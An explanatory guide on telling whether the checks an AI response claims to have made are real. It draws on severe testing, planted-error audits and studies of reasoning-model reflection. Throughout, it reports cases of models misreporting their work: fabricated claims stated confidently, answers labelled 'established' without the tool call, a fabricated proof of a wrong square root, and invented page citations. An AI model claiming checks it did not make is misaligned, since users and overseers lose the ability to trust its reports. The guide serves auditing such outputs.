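# How to tell whether the checks an AI response claims to have made are real

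## What is a stated check, and when is it substantive?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, often say in their responses how they produced an answer, for example that they verified the arithmetic, flagged their assumptions, weighed the opposing view, read the sources or ran the tests. Readers rely on these remarks because few have time to redo the work. A *stated check* is any statement in an AI response that the system carried out a step of verification or method. Some stated checks describe a step that could have caught a mistake, while others are only wording, and the wording may be the same in both cases.

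Suppose that a borrower asks a model for the monthly payment on a loan of 200,000 euros at 4% interest over 20 years, and for advice on whether to take the loan. The response could contain a stated check of any of the five common kinds:

- a claim of verification: "I double-checked the monthly payment."
- a flagged assumption: "This assumes that the rate stays fixed for the whole term."
- a considered objection: "One could object that the fees cancel the savings, but over 20 years they do not."
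- a consulted source: "According to the bank's fee schedule, early repayment costs 1%."
- an action reported as done: "I built the repayment table in a spreadsheet, and the totals match."

### Why the sentence can appear without the check

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then the software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on a large amount of human writing, and from further training in which people or programs scored the model's responses. Nothing in this process requires the model to check a calculation before writing "I verified this". Human authors often end a calculation by saying they have verified it, so the model is likely to write the same thing whether or not it has checked anything.

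A language model can check a sum by working it again using a different method before it answers. The new result then becomes part of the text and influences what follows. An *agent*, which is a language model that acts through tools, can also issue a command that the surrounding software executes, and the actual result is added to the text. A response can say "I verified this" whether or not any such check took place.

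A reader can judge a stated check from at most three things: the answer, the reasoning text and, for agents, sometimes a log. *Reasoning text*, also called chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Some products display it, and others shorten or hide it. A *log* is the record of an agent's actions and their results. The software writes the log, not the model, so the log is much better evidence that a command ran than any sentence in the answer. Readers cannot see the computation inside the model, and reasoning text does not reliably show it. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that reasoning text was on average a less faithful account of what had produced the answer when the question was harder.

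### Three conditions

A *substantive check* is one that the system carried out, that could have failed, and whose failure would have changed the answer. The loan shows why each condition is needed. The correct payment is about 1,212 euros a month. Suppose the response gives 1,056 euros instead, because the model used a 25-year term, and adds, "I double-checked the monthly payment."

If the model wrote that sentence without doing anything else, it could have written it beside 1,212 as easily as beside 1,056, so the borrower learns nothing from it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a real session of this sort. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files but also made up three claims about the study's design. One was a ranked analysis of the attacks a hostile reviewer might make, based on a structure the model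 had never compared with the source documents. The model stated the made-up claims as confidently as the measured numbers. The researcher noticed inconsistencies and pressed the point, and the model admitted the fabrications only after going back to the documents. Because this was a single session, it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026), a preprint, reports tests of two openly available models on small tables with one decisive value missing. The models were told not to guess and that a missing value meant "unknown", not "no". They could have fetched the value with a single tool call. Qwen3-32B skipped the call and still labelled its answer "established" in 33 of 512 responses (6%), while Gemma 4 made the call all 512 times. The rate of such false labels evidently varies between models and setups, and because the test conditions were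 artificial, Qwen's 6% is not an estimate for everyday use.

Suppose the model actually puts the loan figures into the formula again, still using 25 years, and gets 1,056 as before. This check could have exposed a multiplication mistake, but not the wrong loan term. Whether a check could have failed therefore depends on which error we are considering.

Checks that cannot fail are much older than language models. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) describes clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which over 100 patients signed up for. The trials relied on a statistical model, developed by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, that purported to predict how a patient would respond to a given chemotherapy. Researchers normally test such a model on data they did not use to build it. According to a student who raised the alarm,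 the developers removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it, the predictions were no better than chance. The cross-check at Duke had been run, but it had almost no chance of failing. Good intentions would not fix such a check, since, as Mayo (2025) remarks in *Severe Testing*, a sincere attempt to find flaws is not sufficient.

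The remaining condition is that the response must act on a failed check. If the model recalculates in its reasoning text with the correct 20 years, gets 1,212, and still leaves 1,056 in the answer, the check has found the error but the borrower has the wrong number. One of the Qwen responses in Bronder's archive follows this pattern. Its reasoning text first stated that the missing value could change the result, but then treated "unknown" as "no" and settled on an answer.

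When a check has passed, applying this condition means asking whether the answer would have changed if the check had failed. Bronder tested this for the 33 skipped checks by rebuilding the exact state in which each answer had appeared and continuing it with one of three tool replies, equal in length and different in a single character. Qwen withdrew the answer in all 33 cases when the reply disqualified it and kept it in all 33 when the reply supported it. Empty replies changed none of the answers, so another turn and the outward form of a check had no effect without new information. So on these tasks the model would have responded to a real check, but it had not made one.

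### Verdicts

A stated check is *substantive* if the system carried it out, it could have failed, and a failure would have changed the answer. It is *cosmetic* if it lacks any of these conditions, and the reviewer should name which. The reviewer should call it *undetermined* if the available evidence does not settle the matter, as is usually the case when someone sees "I double-checked" in a chat window with no reasoning text and no log.

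Calling a check "cosmetic" does not accuse the model of deception, because the three conditions can be applied without deciding why the model claimed the check. In a post on OpenAI's o3-mini model, Halstead and Westover observe that models sometimes claim to have done tasks they cannot do, and that without reasoning text it can be unclear whether the claim results from error, flattery or deliberate deception.

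An answer with a cosmetic check can still be right. In a separate experiment on 64 tasks of the same kind, Bronder found 21 answers that Qwen had labelled "established" without the evidence to support them. Ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. A program that forced the missing tool call corrected the ten and left the eleven as they were. It is therefore sensible to treat an answer with a cosmetic check as unchecked rather than refuted.

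### How much a pass is worth

Probability theory gives the value of a check in one line. Let *a* be the probability that the check passes when the claim is right, and *b* the probability that it passes when the claim is wrong. The number *b* is the *false pass rate*. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is right by *a*/*b*, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

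odds after the pass = odds before the pass × *a*/*b*

Before any check, a reader might give an answer a 70% chance of being right, or odds of 7 to 3 (2.33), based on how the model has done on similar questions. If the model rereads its answer, and rereading passes 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, the ratio is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. This raises the odds to 2.41 and the probability to 70.6%. If the model instead recalculates the answer by an independent method that passes 95% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9.5, which raises the odds to 22.2 and the probability to 95.7%. If the model only writes that it checked, and would write this whether the answer was right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. The figures for *a* and *b* are invented for illustration.

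| What happened | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 70.6% | 48.3% |
| Independent recalculation | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 95.7% | 11.5% |
| Only the sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% | cannot occur |

Rereading passes more of the right answers than recalculation does, but it provides almost no reassurance because it also passes nineteen out of twenty wrong ones. Although it can fail, it is in practice a cosmetic check. The acceptable level of *b*, the chance that a wrong answer passes, depends on how serious a mistake would be. A reviewer can estimate *b* by planting a known error and seeing whether the check finds it.

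The formula also gives a value for an undetermined check. Suppose a model did an independent recalculation for half of its statements that it verified something, and did no check for the other half. Then *a* is 0.975, *b* is 0.55, and the ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.8. The reader who started at 70% gets to about 81% instead of 95.7%.

A ratio can also fall below 1. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families rated their confidence higher for fabrications than for correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish the two and 1 means it separates them perfectly, the scores were between 0.28 and 0.36. A confidence rating is not a stated check, and other models may behave differently. But if a model wrote "verified" beside 60% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the word should lower a reader's estimate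 that an answer is right from 70% to about 64%.

### Severe testing

Mayo's account of severe testing, which builds on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, develops the idea that a check must be able to fail. In its weakest form, the requirement is that there is no evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it may be false. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". The fuller version requires that the data agree with the claim and that it be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. For a check that either passes or fails, that probability is 1 − *b*, which is 0.05 for the rereading and 0.90 for the recalculation.

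Mayo (1997) states in *Error Statistics and Learning From Error* that we learn an error is absent when a procedure that would very probably have detected it detects nothing. Two of her remarks apply directly to AI responses. The first is that a test may be severe for one claim but not for another. The loan formula check, for example, could expose bad multiplication but not a wrong term. The second is that the high probability of detection need not come from a calculation. This helps because a reader seldom has figures for *a* and *b* but can often see that a given check would have missed a given mistake.

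Mayo is also wary of likelihood ratios used alone, because they can leave out how someone selected the result. If a model tries ten independent checks, each with a false pass rate of 0.10, and reports only that "a check passed", a wrong answer will pass at least one of them about 65% of the time. The relevant *b* is then 0.65, and the reported pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Both *a* and *b* have to describe the whole procedure behind the report, including how the model chose which result to report.

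The best-known objection to severe testing concerns base rates. In *Error Probabilities in Error* (1997), the philosopher Colin Howson argued that a simple counterexample proves Mayo's rule of inference unsound. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, gives a version with numbers. A medical test gives the wrong result for 5% of people who have a disease and 5% of people who don't. One person in a thousand has the disease, and a person picked at random tests positive. A positive result is 19 times as likely for someone with the disease as for someone without it, yet the chance that this person has it is only about 1.9%. The claim "this person is ill" therefore appears to have passed a severe test even though it is almost certainly false.

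Mayo replies that severity is meant to measure how well the data have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Her approach can also use a genuine frequency where one exists, as it does for a person drawn at random from a known population. She adds that the right population for a given patient is often uncertain, since the patient's age and family history may matter. Dethier thinks her reply is correct against the charge of unsoundness, because the classical theory of testing does not recommend its tests for cases like this one. He thinks neither side has arguments likely to persuade the other in the wider dispute over whether we should care about severity or probability.

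Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI response can use both the severity of the check and the starting probability, which is how often the model is right on the kind of question being asked. If a model gets a certain kind of question right one time in twenty, an answer that passes even the independent recalculation, with its ratio of 9.5, has a one in three chance of being right.

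## How can a reviewer find out whether a check could have failed?

A reviewer can estimate a check's false pass rate with an ordinary chat window and some time. They first state what a failure would look like, then plant a known error to see whether the check catches it. They also run the check on correct material to count false alarms, and repeat the task without the check to see whether the answer changes.

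### Naming the failure

Before running anything, the reviewer writes down the result that would have shown the answer was wrong. For the loan payment, this is a second calculation that gives a different figure. "I made sure the comparison is comprehensive" has no such result until someone says what the comparison must contain. "The comparison includes every fee in the bank's schedule" can fail, because a reader can find a missing fee. In the practitioner checklist *Silent Failure Audit*, Rynkowski also asks reviewers to name the result that would change their decision, and to skip the check if there is none.

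An experiment in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) shows what can happen when this step is left out. A model added details to diagrams of the arguments in 112 short texts. For three of the details, the format listed the permitted values, and the model always used them. For the kind of argument, the instructions only recommended a standard list, and 24 of the 112 diagrams contained a label from outside it. The program that checked the format could not flag these labels because it had no list to compare them with, and a reviewing model would have had no criterion to apply either.

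Even a check with a clear failing result can't fail if it has nothing to work on. "Every quotation matches its source" is true of an answer without quotations. Engineers met this problem in model checking, where a program explores every state that a design can reach and reports whether a stated property holds in all of them. Suppose the property is "every request is followed by a grant". If a mistake in the design means that no request ever occurs, the property holds and the engineer learns nothing about grants. Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect such *vacuous passes* in 1997. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, call that paper seminal, although it covered only a restricted set of properties. The general idea is to check whether a property that holds would still hold if it were stricter. Here the engineer can replace "is followed by a grant" with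 "is followed by something impossible". If the property still holds, the original pass did not depend on grants.

The same trick works on a sentence. If "every quotation matches its source and is in Latin" is also true of an English answer about mortgages, the answer contains no quotations to match. In practice, it is quicker to ask how many items the check covered and request the list. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, caution that users regard some vacuous passes as meaningless. This also applies to prose, where a lack of quotations matters only if the answer relies on what somebody wrote.

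### Planting an error

The planting test measures the false pass rate directly:

1. Copy the answer and whatever material the check needs.
2. Change one thing that matters, and record the original text, the new text and why the new text is wrong. In the loan example, replace the correct payment of 1,212 euros with 1,056, the payment for a 25-year term, and change every other figure that depends on it.
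3. Open a fresh session, supply the copy, and request the check in the same words as the original request. Do not mention that there is an error.
4. Count a catch only if the response identifies the planted error.
5. Repeat with other errors. The number of misses divided by the number of trials estimates *b*.

Inserting faults only in a copy protects the original. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University course page, repeats a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that people who insert faults may leave them there. Using a fresh session for each trial gives every trial the same starting point and excludes earlier text in which the model has already called the payment verified.

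The wording of the request matters because telling a model to expect errors changes how it checks. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts containing 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that stressed verification. A reviewer who writes "find the mistake in this" is therefore likely to measure a better check than the one the original response claimed.

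Step 4 keeps a reviewer from counting a lucky rejection as a real catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of AI supervision have mostly tested whether a judge rejects a flawed solution, and much less often whether the judge finds the real flaw. They assembled five collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, in which experts confirmed each solution or marked where it goes wrong. A reviewer can use such collections when planting errors would take too much expertise.

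Planting errors can show that a check that looks thorough misses mistakes. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately corrupted a table of facts taken from published studies and asked a model to review it. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates, so *b* was 0.9 for the dates. Even if the model had passed every correct date, a reader who was 70% confident in a date beforehand should have been only 72% confident after a pass. The model also missed all 40 cells that the researchers had corrupted by swapping columns and rows, and it cited page numbers for these wrong entries in its feedback.

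Detection rates can be higher, but they vary widely with the task. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Across 900 review sessions in ten arrangements, the average share of errors caught ranged from 20% to 40%. These figures are approximate because the scoring program credited any finding that gave the right line number, even if it described a different problem. The program may also have missed correct findings written in English, since the answer key was in Korean.

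### Choosing which errors to plant

Software testers have long evaluated their tests by planting errors, which is called *mutation testing*. If a program passes all its tests, either the program is right or the tests are weak. To find out which, the tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. If a changed copy, or *mutant*, still passes, the tests would have missed that kind of error. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, and its counterpart for a check on prose is 1 − *b*.

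A good score supports the original program only if small changes are a fair sample of the possible mistakes. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that a competent programmer who understood the task well wrote the program, so that even a wrong program is close to a right one. Many errors in AI responses are similarly small, such as a wrong term or an "increase" that should be a "decrease". But the invented study design in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* was not close to anything in the documents, so a reviewer who worries about fabrication should also plant a fabricated source or a made-up finding, not only altered digits. A change that leaves the statement true, such as replacing "about" with "roughly", is not an error, so a check that passes it has missed nothing.

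Detection depends so much on the type of error that a single average can mislead. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own material in fresh sessions and caught 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors that involved missing context. In the manuscript study, neither model found any of the reversed trends with the ordinary prompt, although one of them found about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims. Someone choosing between two loans would therefore learn more from planting a reversed comparison than from planting a misspelled word.

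The reviewer's test should also match the original task in how much material the model receives and how it receives it. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases planted in academic papers. The model found 18 of 30 errors in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 when it was sent 48 papers in six batches of eight. In the larger run it also reported absurd phrases that were in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. The researchers describe this as a collapse with batch size, but the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a small batch with only one paper fewer. It had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve some of them. Either way, a test with text pasted into the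 chat would not have predicted this failure.

### Counting false alarms

A model that reports a mistake every time will catch every planted error, but its check is still worthless. The reviewer therefore also needs to run the same check on correct copies. The share of correct copies that pass is an estimate of *a*.

Bąba and Chudziak measured both numbers for a model reviewing argument diagrams. They planted 404 structural defects, such as a missing field or statements that support one another in a circle, and the model caught between 96% and 100% of each kind. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct diagrams. For a missing field, this makes *a* about 0.90 and *b* about 0.04, a ratio of over 20, so a pass was strong evidence that no field was missing. An objection was weaker evidence than the catch rate suggests, especially where defects are rare. If only one diagram in twenty had a missing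 field, about two thirds of the objections would be false alarms.

The supposedly correct copy must actually be free of errors, which can be hard to ensure. In this experiment, the model raised 261 objections to the supposedly correct diagrams, but 218 of them concerned labels that the researchers had assigned by a mechanical rule, and most of those 218 were justified. Bąba and Chudziak therefore counted only objections to the parts that human annotators had produced. Parekh and colleagues had a similar problem. In one paper, the model reported six errors that the researchers had not planted, and nobody determined whether the model had invented them or found real errors in the published text. A reviewer should use material whose answer can be confirmed another way, such as a loan for which the bank has already issued a repayment table, and should investigate each objection before calling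 it false.

### Removing the check

The reviewer also has to find out whether the response acts on a failed check. The simplest way is to ask for the check and then for the final payment in the session where the reviewer planted 1,056, and see whether that number is still there.

The *removal test* is more general. The reviewer gives the model the same task in several fresh sessions, half with the check and half without, and compares the share of right answers in each set. If the model usually adds the check unprompted, the reviewer can ask for an answer without one. If the shares are the same, the check made no measurable difference on this task. Counting changed answers is not enough, because a check can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

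The test is informative only if the model sometimes gets the task wrong. In two side experiments, on anomalies in agricultural data and on identifying recessions, Song found 100% accuracy in every arrangement and so did not compare them. A single pair of answers is not enough either, since models vary between identical runs. The reviewing model in Bąba and Chudziak's experiment changed its verdict on 6.2% of the correct diagrams when it received them three times. If a model answers correctly in 14 of 20 sessions without a check and in 17 of 20 with one, the observed gain is 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 39.

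Asking a model for a check often makes it write more, and the extra working could improve the answer even if the part labelled "verification" does nothing. To test for this, the reviewer can ask for a longer explanation instead of a check. If that raises accuracy as much as the check did, the extra working explains the improvement.

### How much a few trials prove

If a check misses one planted error in ten, the estimated false pass rate is 10%. The true rate could easily be much lower or higher. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty: it comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For small numbers of trials, a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson works well. With *p* for the observed share of misses, *n* for the number of trials and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

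(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For one miss in ten, this gives about 2% to 40%.

| Planted errors | Missed | Estimated *b* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 35 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 6% to 17% |

The width of the interval matters because a pass is weaker evidence when *b*, the share of wrong answers that pass, is higher. If a reader is initially 70% confident that an answer is right, and the check passes 95% of right answers, a pass raises that confidence to about 99% when *b* is 2% but only to about 85% when *b* is 40%. A check that catches all ten planted errors could still miss one error in four, and a reviewer needs 35 catches without a miss to bring the upper limit below 10%.

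However, ten trials are often enough to show that a check is of little use. For the model that confirmed nine of ten wrong dates, the interval for *b* runs from about 60% to 98%, and any value in that range would make the check a poor one. A reviewer can therefore start with five or ten planted errors and continue only if the check does well. Small samples are less suitable for comparing types of error. Parekh and colleagues found that the model caught 9 of 12 absurd phrases and 6 of 12 reversed claims in the single papers and small batches, but with so few of each, the difference may be due to chance.

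Wilson's formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Errors planted in the same document are not, because a model that skims the document may miss all of them together. Repeated runs can also vary more than the formula allows. In Song's experiment, three rounds of fresh-session reviews by the same model matched 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. The intervals for the best and worst rounds, 30% to 45% and 14% to 26%, do not overlap. Song could not check these records against the raw output, so the cause of the variation is unknown. Spreading the planted errors over many sessions is safer than putting them all in one.

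### Estimating how many errors remain

Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a review has missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, credits H. D. Mills with bringing this idea, known as *error seeding*, to software. It comes from wildlife counts, in which biologists mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a new catch carries the mark.

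Suppose a reviewer plants 10 errors in a long AI-written report and gives it to a colleague, who finds 6 of them along with 9 errors that were already there. The colleague caught 60% of the planted errors. If the original errors were as easy to find, the colleague caught about 60% of those too, so the report contained about 9/0.6 = 15 original errors and about 6 of them remain.

The estimate is sensitive to chance. It would be 18 if the colleague had caught 5 planted errors instead of 6, and about 13 if the colleague had caught 7. Wilson's interval for the catch rate of 6 in 10 gives a range of roughly 11 to 29 natural errors, even if we take the 9 as fixed. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) works out proper confidence limits for Mills's method. The same arithmetic applies to prose, but the colleague's 9 findings have to be real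 errors, and in prose that is often a matter of judgement.

The weak point is the assumption that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. The 1977 report acknowledges that this may not hold, since some errors seem much easier to find than others, and notes that a tester who in practice finds only the easier ones will underestimate the total. If the colleague in the example was twice as likely to spot a planted error as a natural one, the catch rate for natural errors was 30% and the report contained 30 of them, not 15. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* examined the question using 17 programs written independently for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions of these programs, each with one seeded error. Both the seeded and the natural errors varied greatly in how hard they were to find. A reviewer can therefore plant difficult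 errors, but cannot assume that any particular set matches the natural errors in difficulty.

### Planted errors and the original run

Results for AI reviewers give some reason to expect that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Parekh and colleagues cite one study in which the best model found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had inserted into long technical documents, and another in which no model found more than 21.1% of the errors that had led to corrections or retractions of 83 published papers. The two studies used different documents and tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of planting alone. Still, a false pass rate measured with planted errors probably underestimates the rate for natural ones. A reviewer can get a closer estimate by keeping a file of mistakes the model has really made and testing the check on those.

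A fresh run also shows only what the procedure can do, not what happened in the session that produced the original answer. If the check misses most planted errors, the reviewer can call the original stated check cosmetic without knowing whether the model carried it out, because even if it did, the check would probably have passed a wrong answer. If the check catches nearly all of them, the reviewer cannot reach a verdict unless the reasoning text or a log shows that the model made the check in the original session.

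## Does a model check anything when it writes that it double-checked?

Tomasz Machnik published a session in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, gave the square root of 8,587,693,205 as 92,670.00003. The model then "verified" this answer with a false value for the square of 92,670. The correct square is 8,587,728,900, which is 35,695 more than the number in the question, so the root is less than 92,670 (about 92,669.8074).

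The check was well chosen, because multiplying is easier than extracting a root and the correct product would have exposed the error. But the model could not run code in this session, so it generated the product the same way it generated the rest of its text. Machnik calls the result a fabricated proof. The wrong product alone does not show whether the model fitted the number to its answer or multiplied badly. To find out, someone could ask for the square of 92,670 in several fresh sessions that do not mention the root. If the model usually gets the square right in those sessions but wrong after it has already given a root, the answer is influencing the check.

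### How often a recheck changes the answer

A single session cannot show how common such checks are. Several research groups have looked for them in the reasoning text of *reasoning models*, which are trained to write at length before they answer. This text contains many remarks such as "let me verify that". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. A language model marked every line of reasoning that gave a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. A program then compared each answer with the known solution. The researchers counted any text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

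Over 90% of the reflections were *confirmatory*, meaning the model revisited an answer and left it unchanged. The share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly under 2%. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total length, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at checks of intermediate results as well, using four open models and having GPT-5 label the steps. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. Corrections may still have been more common than Kang and colleagues found, perhaps because a slip in one line is easier to catch than a mistake in a finished answer. The labelling also differed. GPT-5 had to judge whether a recheck had found a real mistake, whereas Kang and colleagues could compare answers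 with a known solution.

Both groups found more reflection on easier problems. In the experiments by Long and colleagues, all four models had the highest share of reflective steps on the easier problem sets. A long series of rechecks is therefore not a sign that the model took special care with a difficult question.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

A sound check leaves a right answer unchanged, so a finding that over 90% of reflections are confirmatory doesn't show that nine out of ten rechecks are empty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right at the first attempt. An empty check would confirm all 100 answers, while a perfect check would confirm the 90 right ones and correct the other 10. The finding is therefore close to what a perfect check would produce on easy questions.

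We can tell the two apart only by looking at the wrong answers. Kang and colleagues further trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on another model's reasoning text. They found that when one of these models had written a wrong answer, the next answer in its reasoning text was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time. This figure counts only the mistakes a model corrected, and a model that replaces one wrong answer with another has at least rejected the first. The false pass rate could therefore be lower than the roughly 95% that the figure suggests. The models also solved only about 26% and 44% of the problems, so many of their mistakes were probably on questions they could not have solved.

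Another experiment in *First Try Matters* comes close to the removal test described in the previous section. The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a first answer in its reasoning text. Average accuracy on the five problem sets fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore reduced the error rate from 19.1% to 15.3%, removing about a fifth of the errors on balance. Accuracy fell most, by 5.8 points, on the 2025 problems from a hard American competition. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had reached an answer, which would make the reflections look more useful than they were. Even so, the experiment is evidence that at least some of this text helps the model reach correct answers.

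Long and colleagues removed rechecks more selectively. They built a collection of past rechecks, each labelled by whether it had found an error. Whenever the model began a new recheck, their software looked up similar ones, and if those had rarely found errors, it inserted a short instruction to move on. This shortened responses by up to 20.3% while accuracy stayed about the same. The suppressed rechecks therefore contributed little, but the software had picked them because they were unlikely to help.

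### What readings from inside the model add

Researchers can look for evidence beyond the text by examining an open model's internal values. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this for nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. They used the *logit lens*, a method that converts the values at an intermediate stage of the computation into probabilities for the next word. After each step of the reasoning text, they measured the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed once this passed 30%. They compared this result with whether the model had written the answer yet.

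The two agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the probability hardly moved while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. The researchers call these *confabulated steps*, though they add that the label describes the timing and does not prove that the steps serve no purpose. In a closer examination of 1,704 such steps in 314 responses, the answer the model was committed to never changed. Li and colleagues argue that real verification would have changed it in at least a few cases.

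These numbers support the argument less than they appear to. The researchers selected these steps because the probability of the correct answer changed by less than two percentage points, which excluded large revisions. That probability averaged 85% across the steps, so the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and a sound check would not have changed its answer either.

Li and colleagues also ran a better test by changing the text itself. In 1,733 responses, they replaced one confabulated step with text of equal length from a different problem. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within chance. Replacing a nearby or random step in the same way lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The wording of the confabulated steps evidently mattered less to the final answer than the wording of other steps. On one set of logic puzzles, however, replacing a confabulated step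 lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

But even a clean result from this experiment would not show that a check was empty. Suppose someone recalculates a correct sum and gets the same total. Deleting the recalculation leaves the total correct, but it was still a real check because it would have given a different total if the first one had been wrong. To show whether a check can catch a mistake, the experiment would have to start from responses that contain an error.

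The study is stronger evidence on whether reasoning text is *faithful* to what produced the answer. In one physics problem, the internal reading for Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 89% throughout, but the written calculation produced 0.5 metres per second instead of the correct 1.58. The model then wrote that the result matched none of the options. Someone reading the calculation could not have known that the internal reading favoured the correct option.

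The internal reading can also mislead. In another response, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the inequality that solves the problem while the reading for the correct answer was still zero. The reading jumped to 100% only when the model wrote "the minimum value is 16" in the next step. The method may detect that a model is about to write the answer but miss that it has already done the work. A reader without access to the internal values can check whether the reasoning text contains a calculation and whether it is correct, but not whether the answer came from it.

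### Mistakes in the model's own text

The most informative cases are those in which a model has made a mistake and then gets a chance to find it. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, created such cases with an open-ended task. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7, to supply four trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each of the models' questions had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and could not copy an existing item.

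Three AI judges assessed the questions. When a question failed, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice to itself and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. That rise alone doesn't show successful self-correction, because the models retried only the questions that had failed and kept the ones that had passed, so the score could not go down.

A better comparison is with a second attempt that uses nothing from the first. When the models had to invent questions, 17.2% of the first attempts were valid. Giving the failed questions the same chance again would have raised the total to about 31%, but it reached 28.1%. When the models could look for existing trick questions outside the test, 28.9% of the first attempts were valid. The same calculation gives about 49%, but the actual total was 60.2%. So the models did better than blind repetition when they could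 draw on existing material, but not when they had to invent questions. The calculation is rough, because the questions that failed may have been harder to fix than average.

Weatherhead and colleagues also found that 85.4% of failed retries had the same kind of fault as the first attempt, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. Simply telling the model to replace the failed question worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. The third kind, longer explanations, did best on average. The judges' labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so the exact percentages are less certain than they appear.

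A model can cite the right rule when it checks its work and still miss a violation. In one response, OpenAI's o4-mini considered a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake. It noted that it must not copy from the test, stated that the puzzle was not part of it, and submitted the puzzle, which is a standard item on the test. On the second attempt, the model justified the same choice and submitted the puzzle again. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, models can list the original items when asked. A useful check would have been to write out that list and compare the puzzle with it.

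The software showed these models which questions had failed. Weatherhead and colleagues note that many of the gains earlier research credited to reflection depended on outside signals of this kind, such as a failed software test. A model that writes "I double-checked" in an ordinary chat usually has to notice its mistakes without such help.

It may also matter who wrote the mistake. A model has a *self-correction blind spot* if it misses an error in its own text that it would catch in someone else's. A reviewer can test for this with real mistakes:

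1. Collect wrong answers that the model has given, and ask for a check of each in the conversation where it appeared.
2. Paste the same question and answer into a fresh session, present the answer as a colleague's, and request the check in the same words.
3. Compare how many errors the model identifies in each setting.

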